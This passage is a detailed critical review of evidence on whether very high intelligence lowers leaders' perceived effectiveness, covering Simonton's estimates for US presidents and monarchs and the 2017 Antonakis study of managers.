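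The weight given to criticism also affects the ranking at very large intelligence gaps. An average member scores below zero only if a critic counts for at least about 0.68 of a follower. If critics count for less, as in a more sociable group, the average member ranks above a leader nobody can understand, even if nobody resents being baffled.

### Why the leader does not simplify

Antonakis and colleagues assume that leaders signal their intelligence honestly and do not "dumb down" the message, even though an intelligent person could choose simpler words. Their reasoning is that less intelligent listeners might find this condescending and more intelligent ones might think the leader unsophisticated. They acknowledge that if leaders did simplify and everybody accepted the simpler message, comprehension would no longer matter and the superiority model would apply.

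Both reasons assume that everyone hears the same message. That is roughly true of a televised speech, where a politician addresses professors and school-leavers at once. It is much less true at work, where a manager can write a detailed memo for the engineers and explain the plan in three sentences to the sales staff. The leader can also use intermediaries. Someone 3 SDs above the average could explain an idea to a deputy at 2, who explains it to a supervisor at 1, who explains it to the average worker, and no step would exceed Simonton's limit. Organisations with several levels of management routinely do something like this, though each retelling can lose part of the idea.

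Some ability to simplify would not be enough to remove the downturn. If every leader can pitch a message 1 SD below their natural level, listeners can in effect follow across a gap of 2 SDs instead of 1, but the peak moves only from 119 to 122. The shape of the curve depends on whether the ability to simplify grows with intelligence. If leaders of any intelligence can make themselves clear to everyone with an IQ above 84, a leader loses no followers by being more intelligent, and the curve rises throughout.

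The theory assumes that more intelligent people use more sophisticated language, which may well be true when they make no special effort. But explaining something simply is also intellectually demanding, because it takes a good understanding of the subject and of what the listener doesn't know. Intelligent people may therefore be better at it, at least when they try. The 1985 theory could not settle whether they do so in practice or whether listeners take offence, since these are empirical questions.

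### Influence without understanding

The formulas also assume that people accept influence only from someone they can understand. Yet patients take medicines whose chemistry they don't understand, and airline passengers don't ask the pilot to justify the route, because they rely on qualifications, past results and the opinions of others. A leader who has been right several times may keep the group's support without being understood, especially if the results are quick and easy to see. A new leader, or one whose decisions take ten years to show results, has a greater need for followers to understand the reasoning.

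People may also understand a leader without being influenced. Scientific American's summary of Simonton's proposal mentions that brilliant leaders' solutions could be more complicated to implement. Staff might understand such a plan perfectly and still object to it because it would be hard to carry out. The models have no separate term for this difficulty, or for the impression that a leader is detached.

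The treatment of critics is also slightly inconsistent. A follower can't understand a leader who is more than 1 SD above them, but a critic's objection counts in full however far the critic is above everybody else. If a leader in an average group has an IQ of 116 and a critic has an IQ of 148, Simonton's limit implies that only members with IQs of 132 or more can follow the objection, so most of the leader's supporters shouldn't understand it. The critic might still embarrass the leader in public or influence a superior. But if critics need an audience that understands them, the most intelligent ones do less damage than the formula implies, and the criticism factor should depend mainly on people slightly more intelligent than the leader.

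## Historical leaders: US presidents and European monarchs

Simonton presented his 1985 theory without data. In 1986 he published a study of American presidents in which historians' ratings rose in a straight line with the presidents' estimated intellect, without a peak. He has reported the same result several times since, even though it contradicts his theory.

Hardly any president has a confirmed IQ score, and most died before the tests existed. A historiometric study like Simonton's therefore has to take its measurements from biographies and expert judgments. How strongly the linear relationship counts against the inverted U depends on how accurate these measurements are and on whether historians' ratings would reflect a penalty for very high intelligence.

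### Estimating the intelligence of dead presidents

In 1926 the psychologist Catharine Cox estimated IQs for 301 famous leaders and creators from how early they had developed. She compiled a chronology of each person's childhood and youth, and several raters compared the person's age at various accomplishments with the usual age. Simonton (2006) explains in *Presidential IQ, Openness, Intellectual Brilliance, and Leadership* that Cox divided mental age by actual age, so her figures are ratio IQs, which run well above modern scores at the top of the range.

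Each of the 301 people in Cox's study received four IQ scores, two for childhood and two for early adulthood, with and without a correction for thin evidence. The correction could be very large, raising the childhood IQs of John Adams and James Madison from 120 to 150 because of gaps in the record. Only eight of the 301 had been US presidents: Washington, both Adamses, Jefferson, Madison, Jackson, Lincoln and Grant.

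Simonton's own measure, Intellectual Brilliance, covers the 39 presidents from Washington to Reagan. His research team copied personality descriptions from biographical works and removed everything that identified the president. One profile, reproduced in the slides *Presidential Personality and Performance*, describes a man who "lived in his reason and reasoned in his life". A second team read the anonymous profiles and ticked which of 300 adjectives applied. The raters agreed well enough on 110 adjectives, and a factor analysis, which groups traits that tend to occur together, reduced these to 14 dimensions.

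Intellectual Brilliance is one of the 14, and it is broader than intelligence. *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* (Simonton, 2018) lists how closely each adjective is associated with it. The top four are "wide interests" (.85), "artistic" (.84), "inventive" (.76) and "curious" (.74), with "intelligent" fifth (.64). A president who painted and read widely could score well without being an exceptional reasoner. The scores compare presidents only with each other, so a score of 1 means one SD above the average president, who was presumably some way above the average voter.

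The third measure comes from the psychologists Rubenzer and Faschingbauer, who asked biographers to fill in a personality questionnaire about the president they had studied. One of its scales, scored from 0 to 100, is Openness to Experience, which covers imagination, love of art and willingness to consider new ideas. In the general population, more intelligent people tend to score somewhat higher on this scale. Ten presidents had too few expert raters, which left 32.

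The three measures agree fairly well. Brilliance and Openness correlate at .69, and each correlates at .70 or more with all four of Cox's scores. But Cox rated only eight presidents, so a correlation of .70 with her scores is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to .94.

### How every president got an IQ

Thirty-four of the 42 presidents from Washington to George W. Bush had no score from Cox. In 2006 Simonton estimated the missing scores with a standard statistical procedure, the expectation-maximization algorithm. It starts with provisional estimates, calculates how the measures correlate, uses those correlations to revise the estimates, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

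A president's filled-in IQ reflects only his Brilliance and Openness scores. For example, James Garfield and Chester Arthur, whose childhood development nobody had looked at, both scored 0.9 on Brilliance and had no Openness rating. They therefore received the same four IQs: 129.0, 143.5, 141.2 and 152.3.

The procedure works best if the missing scores are missing at random. Simonton tested for this and found no significant departure from randomness. However, Cox picked her subjects because they were famous, and the presidents without Openness ratings were mostly too obscure to have enough biographers. Fame is closely related to the greatness ratings that Simonton wanted to predict, so the gaps are probably not random. A test with so few complete cases could easily miss the pattern.

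George W. Bush's estimated IQ shows how little evidence some of these estimates rest on. Cox published two decades before he was born, and the Brilliance study ended with Reagan, so his only score was for Openness, where he got 0.0, the lowest of any president. The algorithm used that score to derive a Brilliance score of −0.7 and IQ estimates of 111.1, 121.4, 128.5 and 138.5. Simonton averaged the four IQs to get about 125 and concluded that Bush was clearly intelligent but below average for a president.

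Bush's Openness score was uncertain. None of the few available biographers returned the questionnaire at first, so Rubenzer and Faschingbauer read biographies and rated Bush themselves. They eventually found three raters but still advised caution. Simonton defended the low score with a separate measure of how far a politician's statements consider several points of view. On that measure, Bush scored below every elected president from McKinley to Carter.

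Bush's Openness score is weak evidence of his Brilliance, even if it is correct. William Howard Taft scored 1 for Openness and Harry Truman 1.7, almost as low as Bush, yet their Brilliance scores from the anonymous profiles were 0.0 and 0.2, about average for presidents. Simonton multiplied Bush's Brilliance score of −0.7 by the correlation between Brilliance and greatness and predicted that historians would place him about 0.4 SDs below the average president, or 26th of 42. If Bush's Brilliance score had matched Taft's or Truman's, his predicted rating would have been average or slightly better.

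### Adams, Jefferson and Harding

Which president was the brightest depends on the measure. The IQ column in this table gives the lowest and highest of the four estimates.

| President | Intellectual Brilliance | Openness | IQ estimates | Historians' usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Quincy Adams | 1.2 | 98.0 | 165–175 | Slightly above average |
| Thomas Jefferson | 3.1 | 99.1 | 145–160 | Among the top four |
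| Warren Harding | −2.0 | 10.0 | 108–140 | Often the worst |

Adams has the highest estimated IQ because he was the most precocious child. The Wilson Quarterly's *Smart and Smarter*, a short summary of the 2006 paper, remarks that the smartest president lost office after one term, while the dullest, Ulysses S. Grant, won the Civil War. Jefferson's record counts against reading Adams's defeat as a case of the inverted U. His IQ estimates are second only to Adams's, yet he won a second term, and historians usually rank him just behind Lincoln, Washington and Franklin Roosevelt.

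Jefferson scores far above everyone else on Brilliance and Harding scores last, which matches their places in the historians' rankings much better than their IQ estimates do. Harding's IQ estimates are also a poor guide to his intelligence in absolute terms. The four estimates, all of them filled-in values, span 32 points, from slightly above average to well within the top 1% if read as modern scores.

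Simonton complained in 2018 that people who downloaded the paper focused on the IQs and ignored the Brilliance scores, which he considers far more important. The IQs are certainly the worse measure for finding a peak, because the four sets of estimates average 121, 134, 136 and 147 across all 42 presidents. Depending on the set, the typical president would be either almost exactly at the peak that Simonton's theory predicts for an average audience or nearly 30 points above it.

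### Greatness rises in a straight line

To measure presidential greatness, Simonton averaged ratings and rankings from 12 sources, most of them surveys of historians and political scientists. The experts agree closely, giving the combined measure a reliability of .99. One of the 12 sources, a 1970 survey, also included separate ratings of presidents' accomplishments and strength. The combined measure correlates with these at .97 and .96 respectively, so it seems to reflect judgements of results more than popularity.

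Intellectual Brilliance correlates with greatness at .56 and accounts for about 31% of the differences between presidents' ratings. Openness correlates at .34 and the four IQ estimates at .31 to .35, so each accounts for roughly 10%. All of these are stronger than the .17 correlation between tested intelligence and perceived effectiveness in research on leaders in general.

Part of the .56 comes from other things brilliant presidents have in common. Simonton predicts greatness from six factors: years in office, years as a wartime president, scandals, assassination, having been a war hero, and Brilliance. Together they account for about 77% of the differences in the combined measure. With the other five held constant, a president one SD higher in Brilliance is rated 0.29 SDs higher, about half the effect of a one-SD difference in years in office. When Simonton replaces Brilliance with Openness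 or any of the IQ estimates, the effect drops to 0.19 and is no longer statistically significant.

The most important finding for the hypothesis is in a footnote to the 2006 paper, where Simonton writes that greatness is a positive linear function of Intellectual Brilliance, not a "curvilinear, inverted-U" one. He cites his own 1985 paper as the source of the contrary suggestion. In 2018, a year after he, Antonakis and House published evidence of a downturn among managers, he called the relationship for presidents "strictly positive linear".

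The presidential estimates therefore do not support the inverted U, although people may assume they do because Simonton both proposed the theory and estimated the IQs. He found that smarter presidents were, roughly speaking, better. Scientific American's *How Smart Should the President Be?* contrasts this result with the popular view that presidents can be too clever, quoting the claim that "our most intelligent presidents have often been our worst presidents".

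The article's claim that the relationship is a straight line for IQ goes slightly further than the evidence. Simonton's footnote concerns Brilliance, and for the IQ estimates he reports only ordinary correlations, which show an overall upward trend but not whether it bends. Since most of the IQs are derived from Brilliance and Openness, a separate test for a curve would add very little.

### Monarchs who inherited the job

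Before measuring the presidents' Brilliance, Simonton studied 342 hereditary monarchs from 14 European nations. He extended Frederick Adams Woods's 1906 ratings of royal families, using descriptions in biographical reference works. Rated intelligence correlated at .67 with leadership and at .32 with eminence, or how famous the ruler became.

In the abstract of his 1984 paper, Simonton describes the relationship between intelligence and fame as a J-curve, in which the least intelligent rulers are slightly more famous than those just above them and the most intelligent are the most famous. This is nearly the reverse of an inverted U. A J-curve makes sense for fame because about two-thirds of the differences in monarchs' eminence depended on how many notable events happened during their reigns. Disasters counted as much as triumphs, so a foolish king who lost a war could be better remembered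 than a mediocre one who kept the peace.

Monarchs inherited the throne, so voters had not already rejected the very intelligent ones, as they may have with elected leaders. But inheritance also makes monarchs a poor test of whether followers penalize leaders for being very intelligent. Subjects had to obey a king even if they couldn't understand him, and a king who puzzled his ministers usually kept his crown.

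The .67 is probably also too high. As Simonton acknowledges, the raters knew which monarchs they were rating. A rater who knows that Frederick the Great won his wars is likely to call him both a good leader and an intelligent man. If raters partly inferred intelligence from success, the two ratings would rise together regardless of the real relationship, and any downturn at high intelligence would be hard to find.

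### Brilliant presidents win by less

In the footnote that reports the straight line, Simonton also cites an opposite effect from his 1987 book *Why Presidents Succeed*: highly intelligent presidents are much less likely to win by a landslide. The 2018 paper reports a closely related correlation from the 1986 study, of −.36 between Intellectual Brilliance and the candidate's margin of victory in the popular vote. Brilliance thus accounts for about 13% of the differences in margins, less than half of what it accounts for in greatness.

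Some well-known elections fit this pattern. Harding, the least brilliant president, won in 1920 by 26 percentage points, and Calvin Coolidge, the second least brilliant, won in 1924 by 25. John F. Kennedy, second to Jefferson on Brilliance, won in 1960 by less than a fifth of a point. Adams lost the popular vote of 1824 by about 10 points and became president only because the House of Representatives chose him. Franklin Roosevelt is an exception, since he had a Brilliance score of 0.9 and won by 24 points in 1936.

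The correlation is less certain than the one with greatness. Nationwide popular votes go back only to 1824, and five of the later presidents up to Reagan never won a presidential election, which leaves 29. If the correlation is based on these 29, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −.64 to just above zero. Jefferson, the most extreme case on the Brilliance scale, would not be among them because he won his elections before 1824.

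Election margins also depend on things other than what voters think of the winner, such as the state of the economy, a weak opponent or a third candidate, any of which can easily move them by 10 points. Nor do they predict later reputation in any simple way. *Simple method for predicting American presidential greatness from victory margin* divides American history into periods of public purpose, when presidents who won by large margins tend to get above-average greatness ratings, and periods of private interest, when those who won by small margins do.

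Nevertheless, this presidential result comes closest to the hypothesis, because the judges are the people the president will lead. It is also roughly what Simonton's theory predicts. For an audience with an average IQ of 100, support peaks at a leader IQ of 119, and the average president's IQ is 121 even in the lowest set of estimates. Most presidents would then be at or beyond the peak, where more intelligence means less support.

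However, the same downward slope would appear if voters preferred less intellectual candidates at every level of intelligence. An inverted U also needs a range where support rises with intelligence, and a sample of presidents can't be expected to include one, because people of average intelligence or below rarely become president. The estimates are also ratio IQs, mostly derived from other scores, so the apparent match between 119 and 121 means little.

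The sample includes only people who became president, which probably makes the electoral effect look smaller than it is. If voters do dislike very brilliant candidates, many such candidates lost or never won a nomination, and the few who won probably had some other advantage, such as a strong economy. A better test would compare winners with the candidates they beat, which would require anonymous biographical profiles of the losers too.

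Antonakis and colleagues use the greatness ratings to argue that voters do not select presidents for intelligence. If they did, presidents would differ little in intelligence, so it would be unlikely to correlate strongly with their performance. Yet in their reanalysis of Simonton's data the correlation is .55, or .69 after a correction for measurement error. The correction assumes a reliability of .80 for both measures. With the higher reliabilities that Simonton reports for Brilliance (.90) and greatness (.99), the corrected correlation would be only about .58, but the argument would still hold.

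It rules out very strict selection, but not a moderate preference in either direction. Voters can lean slightly against candidates they find hard to follow even when factors such as incumbency and charisma decide who wins. The Brilliance scores can't show how varied presidents are compared with other people, because Simonton scaled the scores to have an SD of 1 among presidents.

### Too few presidents to rule out a peak

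Antonakis and colleagues did not test for a curve in the presidential data because, as they explain in a footnote, 41 presidents are too few. A year later, Simonton, who co-wrote that paper, described the relationship as strictly linear, which is a stronger claim than the footnote justifies.

In the 2017 data on managers, the squared term explained 3.4% of the differences in ratings. By a rough calculation, a standard test would detect a curve of that strength among 41 presidents only about three times in ten. The odds improve considerably if the analysis also accounts for wars, scandals and years in office, which explain much of the remaining variation. Even so, a study of this size that finds no significant curve has not shown that the relationship is straight.

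The evidence at the top of the scale depends heavily on Jefferson, who scores 3.1, while the next highest president, Kennedy, scores 1.8. Historians usually rank Jefferson among the four greatest presidents, along with Washington (0.3), Lincoln (0.8) and Franklin Roosevelt (0.9). Greatness ratings don't visibly rise between 0.9 and 3.1, so a curve that levels off could fit these four about as well as a straight line. Lincoln and Roosevelt also led the country through its largest wars, which raises their ratings for reasons unrelated to intellect.

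A steep downturn is much harder to reconcile with the data. If greatness followed a parabola that peaked one SD above the average president, Jefferson would be 2.1 SDs past the peak and would get the same rating as a president 2.1 SDs below it, at −1.1. Andrew Johnson, whom historians regularly place near the bottom, scores −1.2. Simonton's theoretical curve falls more gently than a parabola, so Jefferson's high rank is weaker evidence against the theory than against the parabola.

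The presidents therefore provide decent evidence against a sharp fall in greatness within the range of intellect they cover, but much weaker evidence against a slight one.

### Historians judge from a distance

The halo effect, in which a good overall impression of a person improves people's judgement of each of that person's traits, may also have influenced the ratings. Simonton's raters did not know which president they were reading about, but the biographers who wrote the descriptions did. A biographer who admires Lincoln is more likely to call him wise and insightful, and those words stay in the profile after his name is removed.

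Simonton answers part of this objection. Historians' ratings of presidents' character and integrity do not correlate very highly with greatness, so experts evidently don't rate great presidents highly on everything. Of the 14 personality dimensions, only Brilliance correlated with greatness. A general halo should also have raised scores for friendliness or moderation. However, success may make a leader look clever but not kind, in which case the halo would affect only Brilliance.

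The best evidence against a halo comes from a measure that later impressions can't change. One such measure is the number of books a president had published before his election, though this is only a crude sign of intelligence. In a 1981 study, before he had any Brilliance scores, Simonton found that presidents who had published more books before their election got higher greatness ratings. Simonton's slides, *Personal and Situational Factors Predicting Greatness Ratings of US Presidents*, give a standardised effect of .28, almost the same as the .29 for Brilliance.

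Simonton also ran an experiment on how people decide that a leader was great. In 1986 he gave college students short descriptions of anonymous leaders and presidents, covering the same six factors that predict historians' ratings. The students' ratings correlated at .84 with those of the historians, and the students gave the six factors roughly the same weights. They rated leaders as great largely because the descriptions made those leaders seem strong, active and good.

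This offers another explanation for the straight line. Historians and students may share an idea of a great leader that includes intelligence. If so, they would rate a president higher after reading that he was highly intelligent, whether or not his intelligence helped him govern. The experiment doesn't show that historians rate presidents this way, since they know far more than six facts about each one. But it does show that ratings of greatness can rise with intelligence even when raters have seen no evidence that intelligence led to better decisions.

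It also shows why such ratings are unlikely to reflect the penalty that the hypothesis predicts for very high intelligence. Reading that a leader was highly intelligent takes no effort, and the students never had to follow a leader's reasoning in a meeting or a speech.

Historians may also be unusually good at understanding intelligent people. In Simonton's stratification model, perceived effectiveness peaks at an IQ about 19 points above the raters' average. If historians average 125, which is only an assumption, their ratings should peak at about 144. In the lowest set of IQ estimates, only Adams and Jefferson score above 144, so a decline would be very hard to detect. In the highest set, 22 of the 42 presidents score above it.

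If the historians' own intelligence explained the straight line, less educated judges should give presidents less credit for intellect. A poll from 2000 collected ratings from 58 experts and 1,145 television viewers. In 2003, the political scientist Jeffrey Cohen fitted Simonton's six-factor equation to both groups' ratings and found very similar weights. This suggests that expertise isn't the main reason why intellect counts in a president's favour, but the test isn't a strong one because the viewers were probably more interested in history than most voters.

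Some evidence even contradicts the idea that very intelligent leaders seem detached. In 1988 Simonton had new raters score the presidents' leadership styles from the anonymous profiles, and the more brilliant presidents came out as more charismatic. These raters, too, had only descriptions of the presidents. The television viewers had seen a few of the presidents in office, but most of the 41 were dead before television existed. Viewers judged them much as the historians did, without ever having had to follow what they said.

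## Managers tested and rated by their colleagues

The 2017 paper by Antonakis and colleagues is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis so far. The managers it studied took a supervised intelligence test, and their subordinates, peers and superiors rated them. Ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. The evidence on presidents is less direct because hardly any of them took an intelligence test and the historians who rated them had never worked for them.

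Antonakis and House spent six years collecting data because Antonakis suspected that earlier research underestimated how much intelligence matters to leadership. In EHS Today's *Are You Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2017), he recalls nearly falling off his chair when he later saw that the pattern matched Simonton's 1985 theory almost exactly. He then invited Simonton to be a co-author.

Simonton's theory predates the data, but the theory, and presumably the assumptions that turn it into a specific number, were chosen after Antonakis had seen the curve. The agreement between theory and data is therefore less impressive than it would be if the authors had fixed their prediction in advance.

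### Who took part and what the raters judged

The sample consists of 379 mid-level managers, 351 from seven multinational companies and 28 from an executive education course. About two-thirds worked in insurance or food manufacturing. Their average age was 38, about a quarter were women, and they came from 30 countries, with the largest group (139) in Switzerland.

The companies' human resources departments named about 12 raters for each manager: six to eight subordinates, three or four peers, and the manager's supervisor. The researchers asked for a representative selection, so managers could not pick their friends. In all, 2,905 people gave ratings anonymously, an average of between seven and eight per manager.

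Managers took the Wonderlic, a 12-minute test of general intelligence, at the start of a leadership workshop. Some workshops had no time for the test, so complete data exist for only 171 managers, from four firms and 25 countries. They averaged 25.31, with an SD of 6.22. Doubling a score and adding 60 gives an approximate IQ, so the average is an IQ of about 111 and the SD is about 12 IQ points. Scientific American and Fradera (2017), in *Very intelligent people make less effective leaders*, both describe all 379 managers as having taken the test, which makes the sample look more than twice as large as it is.

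The raters described how often the manager showed 13 styles of behaviour. Leadership researchers consider ten of them effective:

- Five "transformational" styles concern inspiring people. They include acting as a role model, presenting an attractive vision and paying attention to each person's needs.
- Four "instrumental" styles concern expertise: watching the business environment, setting strategy, removing obstacles for subordinates, and monitoring results.
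- "Contingent reward" means rewarding people for doing what they agreed to do.

The other three styles are supposed to be typical of bad leaders: looking out for mistakes, stepping in only after something has gone wrong, and avoiding leadership altogether. The raters also judged how effective the manager was and how satisfied they were with him or her. These two overall judgements are closest to what the hypothesis is about, but the authors analysed them only because a reviewer suggested it.

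Colleagues often disagreed about the same manager. Differences between managers accounted for only about 16% of the variation in individual ratings. Averaging the ratings of seven or eight colleagues cancels out much of the disagreement and gives a reliability of about .6, which is usable but far from precise.

### A predicted peak of 124

In Simonton's theory, the peak is 1.2 SDs above the group's average IQ. Nobody had tested the people being led, so Antonakis and colleagues assumed their average was 106, the middle of the range that the test's publisher reports for clerks and general office workers. On a scale with an SD of 15, 1.2 SDs is 18 points, so the predicted peak was 124.

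Other reasonable assumptions give somewhat different peaks. Simonton's estimate for clerical workers was 108, which would put the peak at 126. The raters also included peers and supervisors, who may well be more intelligent than the subordinates. If the peers and supervisors averaged 111, as the managers did, a panel of seven subordinates, four peers and one supervisor would average about 108, which again puts the peak at 126. A group averaging exactly 100 would put it at 118.

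The authors also used the same team average for every manager, although a manager of insurance clerks and a manager of telecoms engineers probably lead quite different groups. Because the study has no data on how teams differed, it can't test the stratification model's prediction that the peak moves with the group. Contrary to a University of Lausanne press release, the results don't show that the best IQ depends directly on the team's average.

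### Controls and measurement error

Intelligent managers may differ from others in many ways that affect their ratings. The regression therefore includes the manager's age, gender and scores on a 240-question personality inventory, in addition to the Wonderlic score and its square. It also has a separate baseline for each company, country and year so that, for example, managers gain no advantage from working in a country where employees rate every boss generously.

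The more intelligent managers in the sample described themselves as less extraverted (a correlation of −.18) and slightly less conscientious (−.15). This could be a side effect of promotion. If companies promote people who are either very clever or very good with people, the cleverest managers will on average be less good with people than other managers, even if the two qualities are unrelated among employees in general. Controlling for personality only partly accounts for this, because self-descriptions are an imperfect measure of how managers treat colleagues.

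Random error in test scores hides a curve more than it hides a straight line, so the researchers also estimated what the coefficients would be if the scores were error-free. This correction affects how large the curve looks, but it didn't create the curve. When they analysed individual ratings without the correction, the squared term was still negative and significant for seven of the nine transformational and instrumental styles.

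### A peak near 120

The squared term was negative for all ten effective styles and statistically significant for eight of them, though for inspirational motivation only at the 10% level rather than the usual 5%. It was not significant for contingent reward and monitoring results. Across all 13 styles, the squared term added an average of .034 to the explained variation. It added a little over .05 when the authors combined the transformational styles into one scale and the instrumental styles into another.

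The simple correlations between the test score and the ten effective styles average only about .12, so a researcher who fitted only straight lines would have missed the curve.

The peak's location can be calculated from the two coefficients. Averaged over the eight styles, they are 0.33 for the score and −0.30 for its square, with the score measured in SDs from the managers' own average. Applying the formula for the peak, −b/(2c), directly to these values gives 0.33/0.60 = 0.55 SDs, which is 3.4 Wonderlic points above the average of 25.31, or an IQ of about 117. The published peak is higher, at a Wonderlic score of 30.05, or an IQ of 120.

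The discrepancy seems to come from how the authors scaled the coefficients. Each published coefficient gives the change in ratings for a change of one SD in its predictor. A standardised score has an SD of 1, but its square has an SD of about 1.4. The squared term's coefficient therefore has to be divided by 1.4 before it goes into the formula:

−0.30/1.4 ≈ −0.216

0.33/(2 × 0.216) ≈ 0.76 SDs ≈ 4.7 Wonderlic points

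25.3 + 4.7 ≈ 30

The same step reproduces the published peak for each of the eight styles to within about a quarter of a Wonderlic point, so the figure of 120 appears to be right.

The peaks for the individual styles range from 117 to 122, all below the predicted 124. Overall effectiveness and satisfaction both peak at about 119. The authors tested whether the curves could peak at 124 and found no significant difference, but this is a lenient test in a sample of this size. A rough calculation from the published coefficients gives the average peak a 95% interval from about 113 to 127, which would also fit a version of the theory in which only comprehension matters.

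Antonakis and colleagues offer two explanations for the 4-point gap. They may have overestimated the groups' average IQ, or the managers' work may have been somewhat more social than task-oriented, which lowers the peak in Simonton's theory. They support the second explanation by noting that agreeable managers got much better ratings, while conscientiousness made little difference.

Their other results don't fit this explanation very well. The peak was slightly lower for instrumental leadership (118) than for transformational leadership (121), though one might expect it to be higher, because instrumental leadership is mostly about tasks and transformational leadership is more about people. The difference is small enough to be chance, and the theory is about what a group needs, not which behaviour its members are rating. Still, the data don't show the peak rising when the task matters more.

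### How far ratings fall

The slope above the peak matters more to the hypothesis than the peak's exact location. Antonakis and colleagues report an average slope of −.61 at a Wonderlic score of 35, so ratings there fall by about 0.6 SDs for each additional SD of intelligence. Elsewhere in the text they give −.37 for the same score, probably by mistake, since their table lists that slope for a score of 32.5.

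Both figures appear to overstate the decline, because the slopes were calculated without dividing the squared term's coefficient by 1.4. Dividing by 1.4 gives a slope at 35 of about −.34, a little over half the reported value. This corrected slope is also less certain, because it is nearly the same quantity as the uncorrected slope at 32.5, which was significant only at the 10% level.

The next table shows the ratings that the rescaled coefficients imply for managers who differ only in intelligence. Ratings are in SDs above or below that of a manager with the sample's average intelligence score.

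| Wonderlic score | Approximate IQ | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | −0.44 |
| 25.3 | 111 | 0 |
| 30 | 120 | 0.13 |
| 35 | 130 | −0.01 |
| 40 | 140 | −0.43 |

A manager at the peak has an advantage of only 0.13 SDs over the average manager. The managers' average ratings have an SD of about 0.4 on the questionnaire's 0-to-4 scale, so this advantage is around 0.05 points. By the same conversion, a manager with an IQ of 140 would score a little over 0.2 points below one at the peak.

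Scientific American's summary that people with an IQ above 120 are "perceived as less effective" is true in comparison with managers at 120, but a manager with an IQ of 125 still gets better ratings than the average manager in the study. The curve drops below the average manager's rating only at an IQ of about 130, and below the rating of a manager with an IQ of 100 at about 140.

Of the two overall judgements, satisfaction with the manager falls somewhat faster beyond the peak than perceived effectiveness does. Even by the paper's own calculation, the decline in perceived effectiveness at a score of 35 was significant only at the 10% level. Colleagues may be more inclined to find very intelligent managers unpleasant to work for than to find them ineffective, but the difference could also be due to chance.

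### No mirror image for bad leadership

Antonakis and colleagues also predicted that the three ineffective styles would show the opposite pattern, a U with its lowest point at 124. If colleagues see managers far from the ideal intelligence as bad leaders, they should report more of the behaviour typical of bad leaders. But none of the three curves was significant, and the one for looking out for mistakes bent slightly in the wrong direction.

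Fradera takes this to mean that very intelligent managers were struggling to use good habits rather than adopting bad ones. The result is also weak evidence against the idea that colleagues simply disliked these managers, since raters tend to mark down someone they dislike on everything. However, avoiding leadership was rare in this sample, with an average score of 0.66 out of 4, so there was little variation for intelligence to explain.

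### Few managers above the peak

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average and SD imply that about 38 of the 171 managers scored above the peak of 30.05 and about 10 scored above 35. The paper does not list the actual counts, which may differ a little because the scores had a slightly longer tail at the top. The highest score was 43, an IQ of about 146, so no manager in the study scored as high as the committee's candidate with an IQ of 150.

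The data above an IQ of 130 come from roughly ten people and some 75 colleagues who rated them. The fitted parabola's shape in that range also depends on the rest of the data, where ratings rise steeply and then flatten out. Because a parabola is symmetric, that pattern produces part of the estimated fall. The negative squared term is therefore better evidence that the relationship is curved than that ratings fall at high IQs.

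Few managers had very high intelligence scores, so one or two unusual cases could strongly affect the curve. The authors found no outliers with a standard search, but a second method flagged one manager, apparently the one with a score of 43. The curve became stronger when they excluded this person, which suggests that the most intelligent manager in the study had better ratings than the curve predicts. Two other unusual cases made no significant difference.

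### Missing scores and too many predictors

More than half of the managers had no intelligence score, because time and logistics allowed the researchers to give the test on only 8 of the 16 occasions when they collected data. The missing scores would be a serious problem if the managers without them were different, for example if people who expected to do badly had avoided the test, but they did not differ significantly from the others in personality, age or gender.

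Another analysis included all 379 managers and estimated the relationships despite the missing data. The squared term was again negative for all ten effective styles, but significant for only six. This analysis is a useful check on the controls, but it adds little new evidence about the curve, because managers who never took the test provide no information about how ratings change with intelligence.

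The number of predictors is a more pressing worry. The regression has 39 terms for 171 managers, or one for every four or five people, counting the baselines for 25 countries, four companies and four years. A model with so many terms can easily fit chance patterns in the sample. Antonakis and colleagues ran simulations with random numbers and found that this many predictors would explain about 23% of the variation by chance. Their real models explained about 55%, which is reassuring about the models as a whole but not about the squared term in particular.

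The authors also predicted each manager's ratings from a model fitted to the other 170, which shows how well the model works for managers not used to fit it. The average error was .333 with intelligence included as a curve and .370 without intelligence. This comparison does not separate the curve from a straight-line effect, but the straight-line term adds so little in these data that most of the improvement presumably comes from the curve.

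The curve remains without most of the predictors, which is the best answer to the worry. Without any of the baselines for company, country and year, the squared term was still negative and was significant for nine of the ten effective styles, one of them only at the 10% level.

The eight or nine significant results are not independent, because the same people rated all the styles and managers who scored well on one usually scored well on the others. On the combined scales, which give a fairer impression of the evidence, the squared term was significant at about the 1% level for both transformational and instrumental leadership. This is decent support for a curve, and it would be strong support if the authors had chosen the analysis before seeing the data.

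### What the ratings leave open

The explanation for the curve is untested. Nobody recorded how the managers spoke or asked subordinates whether they understood their managers. The published results also combine all the ratings, so they don't show which raters scored the very intelligent managers lower. The comprehension explanation mainly concerns subordinates, so if the low ratings came mostly from peers, rivalry would be at least as plausible.

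The managers took the Wonderlic in English, but at least 260 of the 379 came from countries where English is not the main language. Some of them probably scored below their real ability, because a 12-minute test leaves little time to work out unfamiliar words. The peak could then correspond to an IQ somewhat above 120. A high score might also partly reflect good English, which would be an unlikely reason for colleagues to rate someone lower.

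The study also has no measure of what the managers achieved. Antonakis and colleagues think that high intelligence matters greatly for objective results.

Antonakis suggested to EHS Today that employers could screen candidates for the right IQ "fit" once they know the job's demands and the team's average IQ. Paul Sackett, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that "Don't hire high-IQ leaders" would be the wrong interpretation. He thought the study showed a need to find out what such leaders do that lowers their ratings.

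Sackett's reading is easier to defend. The predicted differences between managers with IQs of 111 and 130 are tiny, the employer would have to know the team's average IQ, and a company usually cares more about results than ratings. If the cause is something leaders do, they may be able to change it. Antonakis recommended that very intelligent leaders speak charismatically and use creative metaphors, as he thought Barack Obama did. That advice is hard to reconcile with the theory's assumption that leaders don't adapt their message to less intelligent listeners.

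### Why chief executives may differ

The sample contains only middle managers. Antonakis and colleagues expect chief executives, whose work is more task-oriented, to have a much higher peak or none, but this sample can't test that. The University of Lausanne quotes Antonakis as saying that leaders in strategic roles "will be judged mainly on their performance and the achievement of targets".

Another reason to expect a higher peak among chief executives is that they mostly deal with senior managers, who are probably more intelligent than office clerks. If the people reporting to a chief executive have an average IQ of 120, the formula used for the middle managers puts the peak at 138. A study that found a higher peak among chief executives would have to measure their subordinates' intelligence to tell whether the subordinates or the type of work explained it.

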